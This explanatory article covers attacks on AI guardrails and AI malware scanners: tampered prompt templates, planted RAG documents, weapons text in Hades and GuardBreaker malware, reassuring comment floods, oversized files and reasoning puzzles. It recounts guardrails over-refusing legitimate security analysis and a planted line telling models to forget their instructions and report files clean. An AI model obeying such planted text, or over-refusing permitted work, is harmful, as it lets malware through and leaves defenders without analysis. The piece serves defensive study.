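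The outcome depends on whether the surrounding program fails open or closed, and a developer can easily make it fail open by accident. The late-2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that only counts errors will miss it. Refused requests in a batch come back labelled "succeeded".

Olejnik proposes labeling such a document "assessment incomplete" and checking it again by another route, preferably one that doesn't use a language model. Each document should also have its own session, so that one refusal can't suppress the rest of a batch. The label makes the check fail closed, so an outsider who can slip text into someone else's document could delay it, but that is much better than approving a document nobody has read.

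### Guard models that block safe requests

Anthropic could disable its string because it had chosen the string. Text that triggers a guard model without anyone planning it is harder to remove. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in 2024 and revised in April 2025, Zhang, Xiong and Mao looked for such text.

In the main scenario, the attacker tampers with a prompt template, the saved text that many programs add to a user's question before sending it, such as instructions about the format of the answer. The attacker might change the template through a flaw in the software, or persuade the user to download a doctored one. The user then asks something innocent, the program adds the attacker's words, and the guard model judges the two together.

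Let *f* be the guard's verdict, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Let *u* be the user's question, *t* the original template and *t′* the altered one. Ideally, the attacker wants

$$f(u \oplus t)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(u \oplus t')=1$$

for every safe question *u*, where ⊕ means joining the texts. The attacker can't predict the question, so the added words have to work on nearly anything.

The researchers tested three generations of Llama Guard, a family of guard models whose parameters anyone can download, and Vicuna, a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. Their automated search favoured short, innocuous-looking text that still triggered the safeguard. Adding about 30 characters of English words to safe requests made Llama Guard 3, the newest of the three, block 97.4% of them. The requests ranged from general questions to programming and logic puzzles. With slightly longer text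 that avoided a list of toxic words, the guard still blocked 97.6%. The original Llama Guard was somewhat harder to trigger in both tests, so the later versions had not improved in this respect.

The attack was much weaker against the commercial models, whose parameters are secret. The best text the researchers found by sending queries made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 block 52.7% of requests and GPT-4o block 15.5%. They attribute GPT-4o's resistance to reasoning, but GPT-4o does not normally reason step by step before answering, so it may have been better at recognising nonsense. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 made its predecessor, which has a similar design, block 65.8% of requests but made GPT-4o block only 0.7%, so the attack evidently exploits peculiarities of one family of models.

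Zhang and colleagues also considered an attacker who can add examples to a model's training data. With 20 such examples and a trigger phrase in the template, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of safe requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

An attacker who can edit files on a victim's computer could more easily crash the program, but the paper argues that blocking harmless requests is stealthier. A crashed program obviously needs repair, whereas a user whose harmless questions keep being flagged as unsafe may blame the guard model. No second attack follows the blocking, so this is also a disabling attack.

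The attack could become a diversion through the defender's attempts to fix it. The researchers tried two published defences. One randomly alters the text before the guard reads it, and the other adds text to counteract the attacker's. These lowered the attack's success rate to around 40% at best. But on ordinary traffic, the guard then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

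If 100 of every 10,000 requests were unsafe, a guard with those error rates would stop fewer than 30 of them, let more than 70 through, and block at least 990 harmless requests. An operator who adopted such a defence to stop the complaints would make real attacks much easier, as the museum staff in Athens did when they disabled an alarm. There is no report of anyone provoking complaints for this purpose. The researchers advise protecting the template against tampering and, if many requests start failing, having a person inspect what the program is actually sending, neither of which weakens the guard.

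*From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text that slows guardrails for AI agents by making them reason at length, with delays up to 148 times longer than normal.

### One document that blocks an answer

An attacker may not need access to the user's computer if the model looks up information in documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The collection may include pages that outsiders can write, such as wiki articles or forum posts.

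Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, showed that one planted document can make an AI system refuse a harmless question. The document falsely presents the subject as dangerous or legally restricted, so that answering seems to break the model's own rules, but it doesn't tell the model to refuse. In the paper's example, someone asks a harmless question about a person's identity, and the planted document is a fake record of a court protective order.

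Earlier attacks of this kind gave orders, which newer models increasingly ignore. Planted instructions on a forbidden subject blocked 74.8% of one set of questions on Llama-3-8B, an older model, but only 5.6% on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Another method, which put an order to refuse inside a safety warning, still blocked 87.7% of a different set on GPT-5.2, but a filter that screens new documents for hidden instructions reduced this to zero. These advances against prompt injection don't help much against Li and colleagues' documents, which contain no instructions. After the same screening, the documents blocked 62.1% of questions, averaged over nine models and three sets of questions. The best rival method in each setting averaged 37.1%.

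The attack works only if the search returns the planted document and the model then refuses to answer. On Natural Questions, one of the three datasets, the search returned the document for 82.4% of questions, and GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76.3% of all questions. If all those failures came from cases where the search had returned the document, GPT-5.2 failed to answer in about 93% of such cases, and the attack failed more often at the search step than at the refusal step.

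The success rate counts both outright refusals and replies in which a model says it can't answer. Some of these replies may result from contradictory sources rather than safety concerns. GPT-5.2 was one of the nine targets and also wrote the documents and graded the replies, though people checked some of the grading.

### Why the effect carries over between models

The text that worked on Llama Guard 3 was almost useless against GPT-4o. Li and colleagues' documents transfer far better between models. They developed each document against one model, then tested it on others without using feedback from those models. Documents developed on Llama-3-8B, a small model, blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2. On Natural Questions, the documents blocked at least 42% of questions in all 81 combinations of model and target.

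One explanation is "alignment homogeneity", meaning that companies train models to refuse much the same things, such as requests involving physical harm, social bias or breaches of the law. A believable warning exploits a rule that most models share, unlike nonsense text, which exploits the way one network happens to process words.

If this is right, the same documents should tend to work on all the models, and they do. When a model was blocked on one question but not on another, results from other companies' models identified the blocked one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Particular words don't seem to explain this, since a program given only the wording of the question and the document did no better than guessing within each model and question set.

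But the overlap doesn't prove that safety training is the cause. Some false documents may be more convincing than others, or all models may have low confidence in their answers to some questions. In five models whose internal activity the researchers could inspect, the planted documents did push that activity towards the pattern typical of refusals, which supports the researchers' explanation. Repeating the experiment on models without safety training would be a stronger test.

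The overlap between models limits one common remedy, which is to retry a refused request on a different model. Anthropic now recommends doing this with another Claude model. Li and colleagues tested no Claude models, but the average agreement between their nine models gives a rough idea of how much a retry helps. If a document blocks each of two models 60% of the time, that level of agreement means it also blocks the second in about 70% of the cases where it blocks the first, so a retry recovers about three in ten of the blocked answers. Two models from the same company may well agree more than that.

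Li and colleagues tried six other defences with GPT-5.2. The table shows the share of questions that the documents still blocked.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Screening passages for hidden instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Checking that passages fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
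| Checking each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Checking new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screening new documents with a fake-news detector | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

No defence worked well on all three sets, and a few made the problem slightly worse. One likely reason is that a filter can remove honest passages and keep the planted one, which leaves the model with less evidence against the false warning. Checking a refusal a second time fails because the second check relies on the same document, whose forged evidence supplies a plausible reason for the refusal.

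Limiting who can add documents would remove the opportunity to plant one, but such systems would also lose the open sources that make them useful. The researchers ran their tests offline on public data, so it is unclear how often a planted document would get past the moderators of a real wiki or forum.

As tested, this is a disabling attack because the user loses an answer and the attacker gains nothing elsewhere. It would become a diversion if the question were used as a check, such as whether a supplier has broken the law, and a refusal let the supplier pass. Each document blocks only the question it targets, so the rest of the system would keep working and its operators would have little reason to suspect an attack.

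## Weapons text in malware that makes AI scanners refuse to read on

In June 2026, security researchers found malware meant to stop AI models partway through a security check. The attackers had put a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons at the start of a file, ahead of a program that steals passwords and access keys. An AI scanner that refused the request might never report the malware. Olejnik and Frichette had described much the same diversion, using Claude's test string, as possible. These attackers tried it in a real campaign, and no AI company could withdraw their text the way Anthropic withdrew its string.

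### How an AI scanner reads a package

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A package can run code as soon as someone installs or loads it, often on a machine that holds the keys to a company's servers. An attacker who slips a malicious version into a registry can therefore attack everyone who downloads it.

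Conventional scanners look for suspicious patterns in code. Malware writers respond by scrambling their code so that it unscrambles only when it runs. A language model can often work out what scrambled code does, or at least flag the scrambling as suspicious, since legitimate packages have little reason to hide their contents.

Cohen (2026) explains how such a scanner works in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, an article from the security company JFrog. In the instructions, the developer tells the model that it is a malware analyst and asks whether the file is dangerous. The scanner pastes in the file directly after these instructions. Another program then acts on the model's answer, for example by blocking the package or letting it through.

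When a computer runs the file, it skips the comments, which are notes programmers leave for one another, but the model reads them. Attackers can therefore use a comment to influence the model without changing what their program does.

### The Hades packages

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself. It steals the credentials programmers use to publish packages, then publishes infected versions of those packages. According to *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, a history by the security company Zscaler, the worm appeared on npm in September 2025 and reached PyPI in March 2026. Zscaler links the earlier waves to a group called TeamPCP. The group publicly released the worm's source code in May 2026, so it is less certain who was behind the later waves.

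The attackers had already bypassed other protections. In May they ran their code inside the project's own publishing system, so the 84 infected files they published had valid certificates of origin. On 5 June they planted settings files that could run code when someone opened a project in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code. In response, GitHub, which hosted the projects, disabled 73 of Microsoft's code repositories.

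The wave with the weapons text came a few days later. Zscaler uses the name "Miasma" for the March wave on PyPI, and the news site SC Media uses it for a variant on npm, but both call the June wave on PyPI "Hades". The security company Socket reported the first 37 Hades files, across 19 packages, on 7 June and found 23 more infected package versions the next day. Some packages were real research tools that the attackers had hijacked, and others were fakes with names like "rsquests", meant to catch people who mistyped the name of a popular package.

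*Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, describes six of the hijacked tools. University groups and biotech companies use them for work such as genomics and analyzing patients' symptoms. The package Raj dissected contained a JavaScript file of over five megabytes. The file opened with a long comment requesting instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons, and the malware followed directly.

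The malware collects cloud keys, publishing credentials, password manager contents and the keys to AI coding tools. It also tries to send data to a nonexistent address on Anthropic's site. Raj thinks this is camouflage, because companies that use Claude let traffic to Anthropic through their firewalls. The attackers wanted this traffic to pass as ordinary use of AI, and they wanted AI scanners to treat the weapons text as a forbidden request.

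Socket's researchers thought the comment was probably there to trigger a refusal. In the passage Schneier quoted, they also suggested it might confuse the model or make it classify the file too early. StepSecurity, another security company, interpreted the opening text differently and, according to Zscaler, found an instruction to ignore the scrambled code and report the package as clean. The attackers may have used different text in different files, or tried both approaches at once.

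### From a false "clean" verdict to no verdict

A year earlier, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware sample containing a line meant to produce a false negative rather than a refusal. The line told any model that read it to forget its instructions and answer that it had found no malware. Someone in the Netherlands had uploaded the sample anonymously to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware. Check Point tried it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the line and continued their analysis. The malware seemed half-finished, and Check Point could only guess why its author had included the line.

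To get a false "clean" verdict, an attacker has to make the model follow planted instructions. Developers train models to resist this, and Li and colleagues found that newer models increasingly ignore instructions planted in documents. An attacker can cause a refusal without the model obeying anything, because the model or its guardrail only has to recognise a forbidden subject, which developers have worked hard to make it do. Cohen concludes that the attackers behind the JFrog sample wanted the scanner to give no verdict at all.

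A missing verdict helps them only if the scanner treats it as good news. Let *r* be the chance that the scanner refuses to analyse a malicious file, and *q* the chance that a refused file then gets through. Let *m* be the chance that the model overlooks the malware when it does finish. The malware's overall chance of getting through is

$$rq+(1-r)m.$$

Whether weapons text helps the attacker depends on how the scanner handles refusals. In an invented example, the model overlooks one malicious file in ten, and weapons text makes it refuse half the time. If the scanner fails open, counting every refusal as a pass, the malware's chance of getting through rises from 10% to 55%. If it fails closed, sending every refused file to an analyst who recognises the malware, the chance falls to 5%, and the attacker would have done better to leave the text out.

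### GuardBreaker

By the end of August, the technique had appeared in an attack on a Ukrainian target by UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia. The security company ESET, which named the technique GuardBreaker, found it in a script from the opening phase of the attack. A comment in the script asked for help with a nuclear weapon. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, which only this group uses and which brings in further malware.

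UAC-0099 typically targets transport and energy organisations, according to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026). It has also handed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russia's military intelligence agency.

ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected AI in the target's defences. It notes that in other recent attacks the group also checked whether well-known analysis tools were running. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so its presence doesn't show that UAC-0099 knew what this target was using. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reports don't name any model or security product that GuardBreaker got past.

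A refusal may matter more in an attack like this than it did on PyPI. Many companies scan new packages on a public registry, and a report from any one of them can get a package removed for everyone. When a script is sent to a single target, that target's defences may be the only ones that scan it.

### JFrog's test of one file

JFrog's researchers tested how various AI products reacted to this kind of text. They used a Shai-Hulud file that opened with what looked like classified documents about weapons. The file seems to come from an npm package, not one of the Hades packages on PyPI. The researchers gave it to models in chatbots, through APIs, in the coding agent Claude Code and on their own computer.

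Every Claude setup blocked the analysis. Google's Gemini blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen, read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the scrambled code.

Cohen thinks the results depended on whether a guardrail stood in front of the model. Gemini's mixed result suggests that the difference wasn't mainly in how well the models understood code, and Cohen found further evidence by watching the answers appear. In the blocked cases, the model began by pointing out the suspicious code and even the planted text, but the guardrail then replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal.

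When Microsoft's service rejected the name of a Japanese sweet, Yoshioka couldn't tell whether the model or an outside filter was responsible. Here the order of events suggests an outside filter, because a refusal by the model itself would be unlikely to start with a list of the evidence. The model was already recognising the malware, so making it better at that would not have solved the problem. A scanner that saved the unfinished answer might have had enough information to raise an alarm.

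The test used only one file, and Cohen doesn't say which model versions the team used or how often it repeated each run. Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails. JFrog sells security software, as do most of the companies that have reported on this technique.

A more serious gap is that Cohen reports no run of the same file without the weapons text. The guardrails might have reacted partly to the malware, since Anthropic had recently restricted cybersecurity requests too. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), a security researcher's blog post from April, describes Claude Code blocking a question about new configuration options in Git, a common programming tool. Testing JFrog's file again without the weapons text would have shown how much the text contributed.

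### Other tests

In April, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reported a very different result for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked the model to unscramble code to which they had added text with no function, some of it about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons text had no effect, and in all seven tests the model identified the added text as dead code or prompt injection.

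In June, an X user gave the Hades file to another Anthropic model, Fable, and the chat paused. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reported this attempt but called it "by no means scientific". The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the text, task and model were different. Anthropic may also have changed its guardrails between April and June.

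The broadest study is *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, October 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos. It examines 84 samples from four malware families, which Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All of them contain text meant to influence AI analysis. The best techniques produced the outcome the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs. That figure doesn't show how often weapons text causes a refusal, because some of the samples contain reassuring notices instead of forbidden subjects.

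A 35% success rate is more worrying for a technique that takes a minute to add than for one that takes months to develop, provided the text doesn't also make the malware easier to find.

### Has it defeated a working scanner?

No published account shows weapons text getting malware past a scanner that a company or registry relies on. Socket described the technique as a practical trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems", meaning scanners that start by giving a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. Tom's Hardware assumed that specialised scanners would be better configured. It was more concerned about programmers asking a chatbot for a quick check, or AI models that automatically scan code before a company uses it.

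The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring. If a scanner lets through a file that its AI refused to read, its records may look normal, and the company may learn of the theft much later or not at all.

What happened to Raj's six packages is better documented. The attackers uploaded them at 03:09 and 03:10 UTC on 8 June. Endor Labs reported them to PyPI, which quarantined the first at 03:12 and the last at 03:33, so each was available for 3 to 23 minutes.

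For comparison, PyPI (2026) took 2 hours and 32 minutes to quarantine an infected version of LiteLLM, a popular package that attackers had hit earlier in the same campaign. The first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes. The difference may have more to do with who was watching than with the malware, but the weapons text didn't stop Endor Labs from finding the six packages quickly.

Raj doesn't say what first alerted the company, but there were plenty of clues unrelated to AI. The attackers had uploaded the Python packages with a JavaScript tool, and the new version numbers didn't match any release in the projects' own code repositories. The npm file that JFrog tested was just as conspicuous. Its package should have contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't run, but it ran a program when installed.

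Socket said that conventional methods still worked, including searches for known patterns, analysis of the code's structure and rules about suspicious behaviour. A pattern search gives the same result whatever the comment above the code is about. But conventional scanners can miss things. In some Hades packages, the attackers hid the code that launched the malware inside a compiled file, where a scan of the readable Python code would not find it. Tom's Hardware also reports that the malware can erase itself when it detects a sandbox, an isolated machine where analysts run suspicious programs.

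Some of the theft succeeded. Stolen data began to arrive in the attackers' GitHub account within about 20 minutes of the uploads, while the last of the six packages was still available. That data may have come from victims of the other Hades packages. In either case, nothing published shows that the weapons text contributed. Hades had everything needed for a full diversion, but it isn't known whether any scanner responded as the attackers hoped and let the malware through.

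### Are models too ready to refuse?

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, has warned against giving refusals too much weight. Cohen similarly argues that a company that spends a year making its model more cautious also gives attackers a more reliable way to disable it.

Bianco (2026), in the Talos newsletter *Sorry, I can't help with that*, explains that intruders normally have to stay hidden at every step because defenders only need to notice them once. If the AI agents in a security operations center refuse to continue, the investigation may slow down or stop until a person steps in, and the intruder may finish in the meantime. Bianco doesn't oppose guardrails, but objects that an AI company sets them and the security team can't adjust them to the threats it faces.

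The argument for keeping strict refusals is that a model could help someone who really wanted such weapons. According to Futurism, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND found that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development". Helping one such person could be far worse than refusing thousands of harmless requests.

The size of this danger is disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the guardrails, have both played down experts' warnings about what chatbots might reveal. Alex Sanderford, who heads Anthropic's safety policy and enforcement, said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act.

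Strict refusals should be compatible with malware scanning, because a scanner has to read a request for a weapon but never has to answer it. A report that a file contains such a request and also steals passwords wouldn't help anyone build a bomb. A guardrail that checked only the scanner's output for dangerous weapons information should therefore let the report through. Companies also check the incoming text, presumably because they don't trust themselves to catch every dangerous answer.

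They could relax that check for malware analysts, but anyone can write instructions telling a model it is a malware analyst. A middle course is to vet customers. After Claude Code blocked the question about Git, Helton applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A few days later, Anthropic approved Helton for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" but kept some work, such as writing ransomware, off limits. Claude Code then wrote ransomware anyway, and Helton found the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". Helton compares the programme to the checks banks make on new customers, which tie an account to a real person but don't guarantee what that person will do.

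Approval of this kind might not have helped with Hades, because it covered cybersecurity and the Hades text was about biological and nuclear weapons. Malware analysts need a model to keep reading when it encounters a request for a weapon, but not to fulfil the request, so a vetting programme would have to relax only the restriction on reading.

Bianco would instead let each security team set its own guardrails and, with authorisation, temporarily remove particular ones. Teams can get closer to this by running a model on their own computers, as JFrog did with Qwen. But attackers can download the same model and run it without the original company's outer guardrails.

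### Remedies for scanners

The most important remedy, which Cohen, ESET and Zscaler all recommend, is never to count a refusal as a pass. This reduces *q* to zero in the formula above, so a refusal gains the attacker at most some time. It works even if the model refuses every time, and it doesn't require predicting what text attackers will use next.

A file that an AI scanner refuses to analyze still has to be checked another way. Cohen suggests conventional analysis, a sandbox or a human reviewer. Having people review every refusal may create a bottleneck, so it makes sense to try the automated methods first and hold the package until one of the checks is conclusive. ESET also advises companies to find out what their AI tools inspect, how the tools fit into the decision process, and what happens when they refuse or can't finish.

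Scanners should run conventional detection regardless of the AI model's output. If a scanner runs it only after the model flags something suspicious, a refusal can prevent both checks. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice president for AI, told Help Net Security that some conventional detection layers may also be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

ESET also recommends using more than one model. In JFrog's test, Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis, and asking ChatGPT as well would have allowed the analysis to continue. But Li and colleagues found that models from different companies often refuse the same things, so a second model is useful but a poor substitute for the other checks.

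Developers can also separate the file from their instructions. Cohen advises putting the file in a clearly marked block and telling the model to treat everything inside as material to analyse. This should help most against embedded instructions to report a file as clean, although David C warned that no such separation is complete. It may do less against refusals, because a guardrail outside the model checks the whole input and may ignore the markings.

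The planted text can help the defender. A legitimate package has little reason to contain a request addressed to an AI, least of all a request for a weapon. Fetterman notes that such text has to be in plain language to work, which makes it detectable, and Talos searches for it to track new malware. There will be some false positives, because software for testing guardrails may contain similar requests, and biology packages like the ones Hades hijacked may mention dangerous germs for good reasons. The text should therefore prompt a closer look.

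Companies should test the exact setup they plan to use, since Gemini reacted differently in its chatbot and through its API. A more powerful configuration isn't necessarily safer. Bianco reports that when Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work, higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

Finally, Zscaler recommends a waiting period before anyone in a company can install a newly released package. A one-day delay would have kept out all six of Raj's packages and the infected version of LiteLLM, even if the company's own scanner recognised none of them. The waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions. It doesn't protect against a script like UAC-0099's, which doesn't come from a public registry where someone else might find it first.

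## Bulky files and decoy problems that use up a model's attention

The weapons text in the Hades files made them look more dangerous, so that a scanner would stop reading. An attacker can also try to reassure the scanner, or give it so much to read that it overlooks the malicious part. In March 2026, researchers at Cloudflare, an American company whose network delivers and protects websites, found a script with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. The script ran on Workers, Cloudflare's service for hosting small programs, where users were tunnelling traffic through the company's network.

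Attackers use reassuring notices and bulky files to cause a false negative directly. Neither is a decoy threat, because neither looks dangerous, but both take up the same limited attention that a decoy would. Cloudflare's tests give unusually clear evidence of what happens when an attacker overdoes these tactics.

### Reassuring notices in malicious scripts

Cloudflare (2026) took 100 scripts that it had already blocked as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for proxies. The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 notices at random points in each script, in English and four other languages, and asked seven models whether the result was malicious. They don't name the models, but they call three of them "frontier" and the four cheaper, faster ones "non-frontier". The experiment took 18,400 calls. (That number fits eight models better than seven, since 23 versions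 of 100 scripts make 2,300 calls per model.)

The table shows the share of scripts that each model flagged.

| Model | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

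Adding 20 notices cut one cheap model's detection rate from 90% to 67% but made four of the other six models more suspicious. Average detection across all seven was 68% without notices, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000.

Every script in the test was malicious, so the results don't show how often the models would flag harmless ones. A model that labelled everything malicious would score 100%. The cheap model that rose from 65% to 91% may have become more likely to flag scripts with comments without getting better at recognising malicious code.

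Other research also suggests that reassuring comments are a weak trick. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight kinds of comment on eight models, using 100 code samples with security flaws. According to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), the comments had no significant overall effect but caused 28 individual misses, which may be enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

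Cloudflare also says that models stereotype languages, and that the second and third frontier models, for example, are biased against Chinese and Arabic notices, but its figures support this only weakly. With 1,000 notices, the second frontier model flagged 69% of scripts when the notices were in Chinese, 67% in Arabic and 68% in English. The clearest difference was in the third non-frontier model, which flagged 68% with English notices and 82% with Russian ones.

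### Do notices work best when they are a tiny part of the file?

Cloudflare argues that the proportion of notices matters more than their number. When notices made up less than 1% of a script, a range the company calls the "bypass zone", the models detected 53.3% of cases, compared with 67.3% when there were no notices. When notices made up more than a quarter of a script, they detected at least 98%.

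But the proportion depends on the size of the script as well as on the number of notices. If a notice is 500 characters long, a single one fills 1% of a 50 KB script, while a 3 MB script would need 60. Scripts in the bypass zone therefore tend to be large, and the models missed most of the largest scripts anyway:

| Size of script | Number of scripts | No notices | 1 notice | 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
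| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Among scripts of similar size, 20 notices lowered detection by at most about 7 points, in a group of three scripts. The overall detection rate, weighted by the number of scripts in each group, is 67% both with no notices and with 20.

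The bypass zone could appear even if notices had no effect. Without them, the models caught about 91% of the scripts under 3 MB and 17.6% of the larger ones. If slightly more than half the verdicts in a group were on the larger scripts, its detection rate would be about 53%. Cloudflare doesn't publish the mix, but larger scripts could plausibly account for most of the verdicts, because notices make up less than 1% of a 3 MB script in most versions. File size may also explain the high detection rate among scripts with the largest share of notices. Notices can fill a quarter of a script only if it is fairly small, and the models already caught about 96% of scripts under 500 KB without any notices.

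So an attacker would gain little from careful dosing, except perhaps against a model like the first non-frontier one.

### Why a thousand notices give a script away

The results for each model are better evidence that notices can backfire, because they compare the same 100 scripts with and without notices. Only 67 of the scripts were under 3 MB, so a model that flagged 91 of the 100 must have flagged at least 24 of the 33 largest, which models usually missed. It probably didn't find the malicious code in every one of those, but it would have seen plenty of notices wherever it looked, since they were scattered throughout each script.

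A model that suspects the notices is reasoning correctly. Let *M* mean that a script is malicious and *N* that it contains these notices. Then

$$\frac{P(M\mid N)}{P(\neg M\mid N)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}\times\frac{P(N\mid M)}{P(N\mid \neg M)}.$$

An honest programmer might write a comment saying that a script is safe, so one such comment barely changes the odds that the script is malicious. Hardly any honest programmer would write a thousand of them, so a thousand are strong evidence that the script is malicious, regardless of their content.

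Repetition had the opposite effect on the guard in Athens, who could blame each new beep on a faulty door. An AI reviewer that receives a thousand messages has no similar explanation for them. Repeating a decoy works only if the defender has a harmless explanation that becomes more believable with each repetition.

With 1,000 or more notices, the first and third frontier models did sometimes return garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict, which could help an attacker. Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happened or why. The thousand other passages addressed to the model may have drawn its attention away from the request for a verdict in a fixed format. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found a related problem in four leading models that were searching for information. As the text in their context grew, they gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers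 long before their context windows were full.

Like a refusal, a garbled verdict lets the script through if the scanner fails open.

Cloudflare recommends removing all comments before a model reads the code. This takes little effort and would also have removed the weapons text from the Hades files. Such text is a useful clue, so a scanner could record any messages to an AI before removing the comments. Cloudflare also advises asking the model narrower questions, such as whether a script is for phishing, and checking the comments' claims against what the code does.

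### Files too large to read

Cloudflare considers the effect of file size its most important finding, since models caught only 12 to 18% of the scripts over 3 MB. Many of these scripts consisted mostly of harmless third-party library code. Cloudflare says the malicious lines may lie outside the model's context window, or the harmless code around them may dilute the model's attention.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers varied the number of notices but not the size of the scripts. They never added library code to a small malicious script and tested it again, so the large scripts may have been harder to judge for other reasons. They also shortened 47 scripts to fit the models' windows, which held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB of text, so every script over 3 MB was too big for all the models. If shortening a script removed its malicious lines, the model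 could not have found them.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found the problem of cut-off text in 28% of the papers it examined.

A larger context window doesn't seem to have been enough either. The first non-frontier model had the smallest window, yet it flagged 90% of the original scripts, including at least 23 of the 33 largest. The third frontier model had the largest window and flagged 62%. The first non-frontier model may simply have labeled scripts malicious more readily. The test included no harmless scripts, so it can't rule this out.

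A stronger test shrinks the same file and scans it again. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) did this with JavaScript files from npm, the package registry that Shai-Hulud attacked. All four researchers work for Socket, which sells this kind of scanning. They give a real example from 4 June 2026, when attackers compromised a package with over 100,000 downloads a week. The malicious code was inside a 4.5 MB file, written as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers that turned back into a program when the file ran.

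Scrambling code like this also makes it longer. A one-line program that prints "Hello World!" takes 6 tokens, but 790 after a standard scrambling tool is applied. When a file is too long for the model to read at once, a scanner has to split it, cut it short or skip it.

The CASHEWS program unscrambles what it can, separates a bundled file into its parts, keeps the code that could affect risky operations, and shortens very long names and strings. If the result is still too big, it sends the model the three parts that look most relevant. The researchers tested it on 512 files of over 25,000 tokens each, using three models and two types of scanner. In five of the six combinations, the scanner could not process about 30% of the original files. Because nobody could check that many by hand, the researchers counted these files as passed, which means the scanner failed open.

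Across the six combinations, scanners missed 28% to 40% of the malicious files in their original form and 16% to 22% after CASHEWS processed them. Nearly every processed file fitted within the models' input limits. False positives rose by at most 1.7 points, and on large files the whole process cost about a third less because the models had less text to process.

Much of that improvement came from scanners reading files they had previously skipped, so it doesn't measure dilution either. Content may matter too. When CASHEWS shortened a long encoded string in one file, a model's maliciousness score for that file rose from 0.3 to 0.9. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) likewise found that when models search long texts, most of the lost accuracy is due to passages that compete with the right one, and little to length itself. Library code that legitimately sends data over the internet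 might compete this way with a few lines that steal passwords.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows how CASHEWS works could make it remove the malicious code or waste computing time. They limit the time and memory each step can use, and a step that reaches its limit returns a partial result or does nothing. The file may then still be too large, and someone has to decide what to do with it.

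### Puzzles that make a model think too long

A short text can also be expensive to process if it makes the model reason at length. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer. Providers often hide these steps from users but still charge for the tokens.

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in material that a model would look up to answer a question, such as a Wikipedia article. The model worked on the puzzle, then usually answered the original question as well as it would have without the puzzle. The person asking would notice at most a delay, while the company running the chatbot paid for the extra tokens. Newer models have since been added to the paper.

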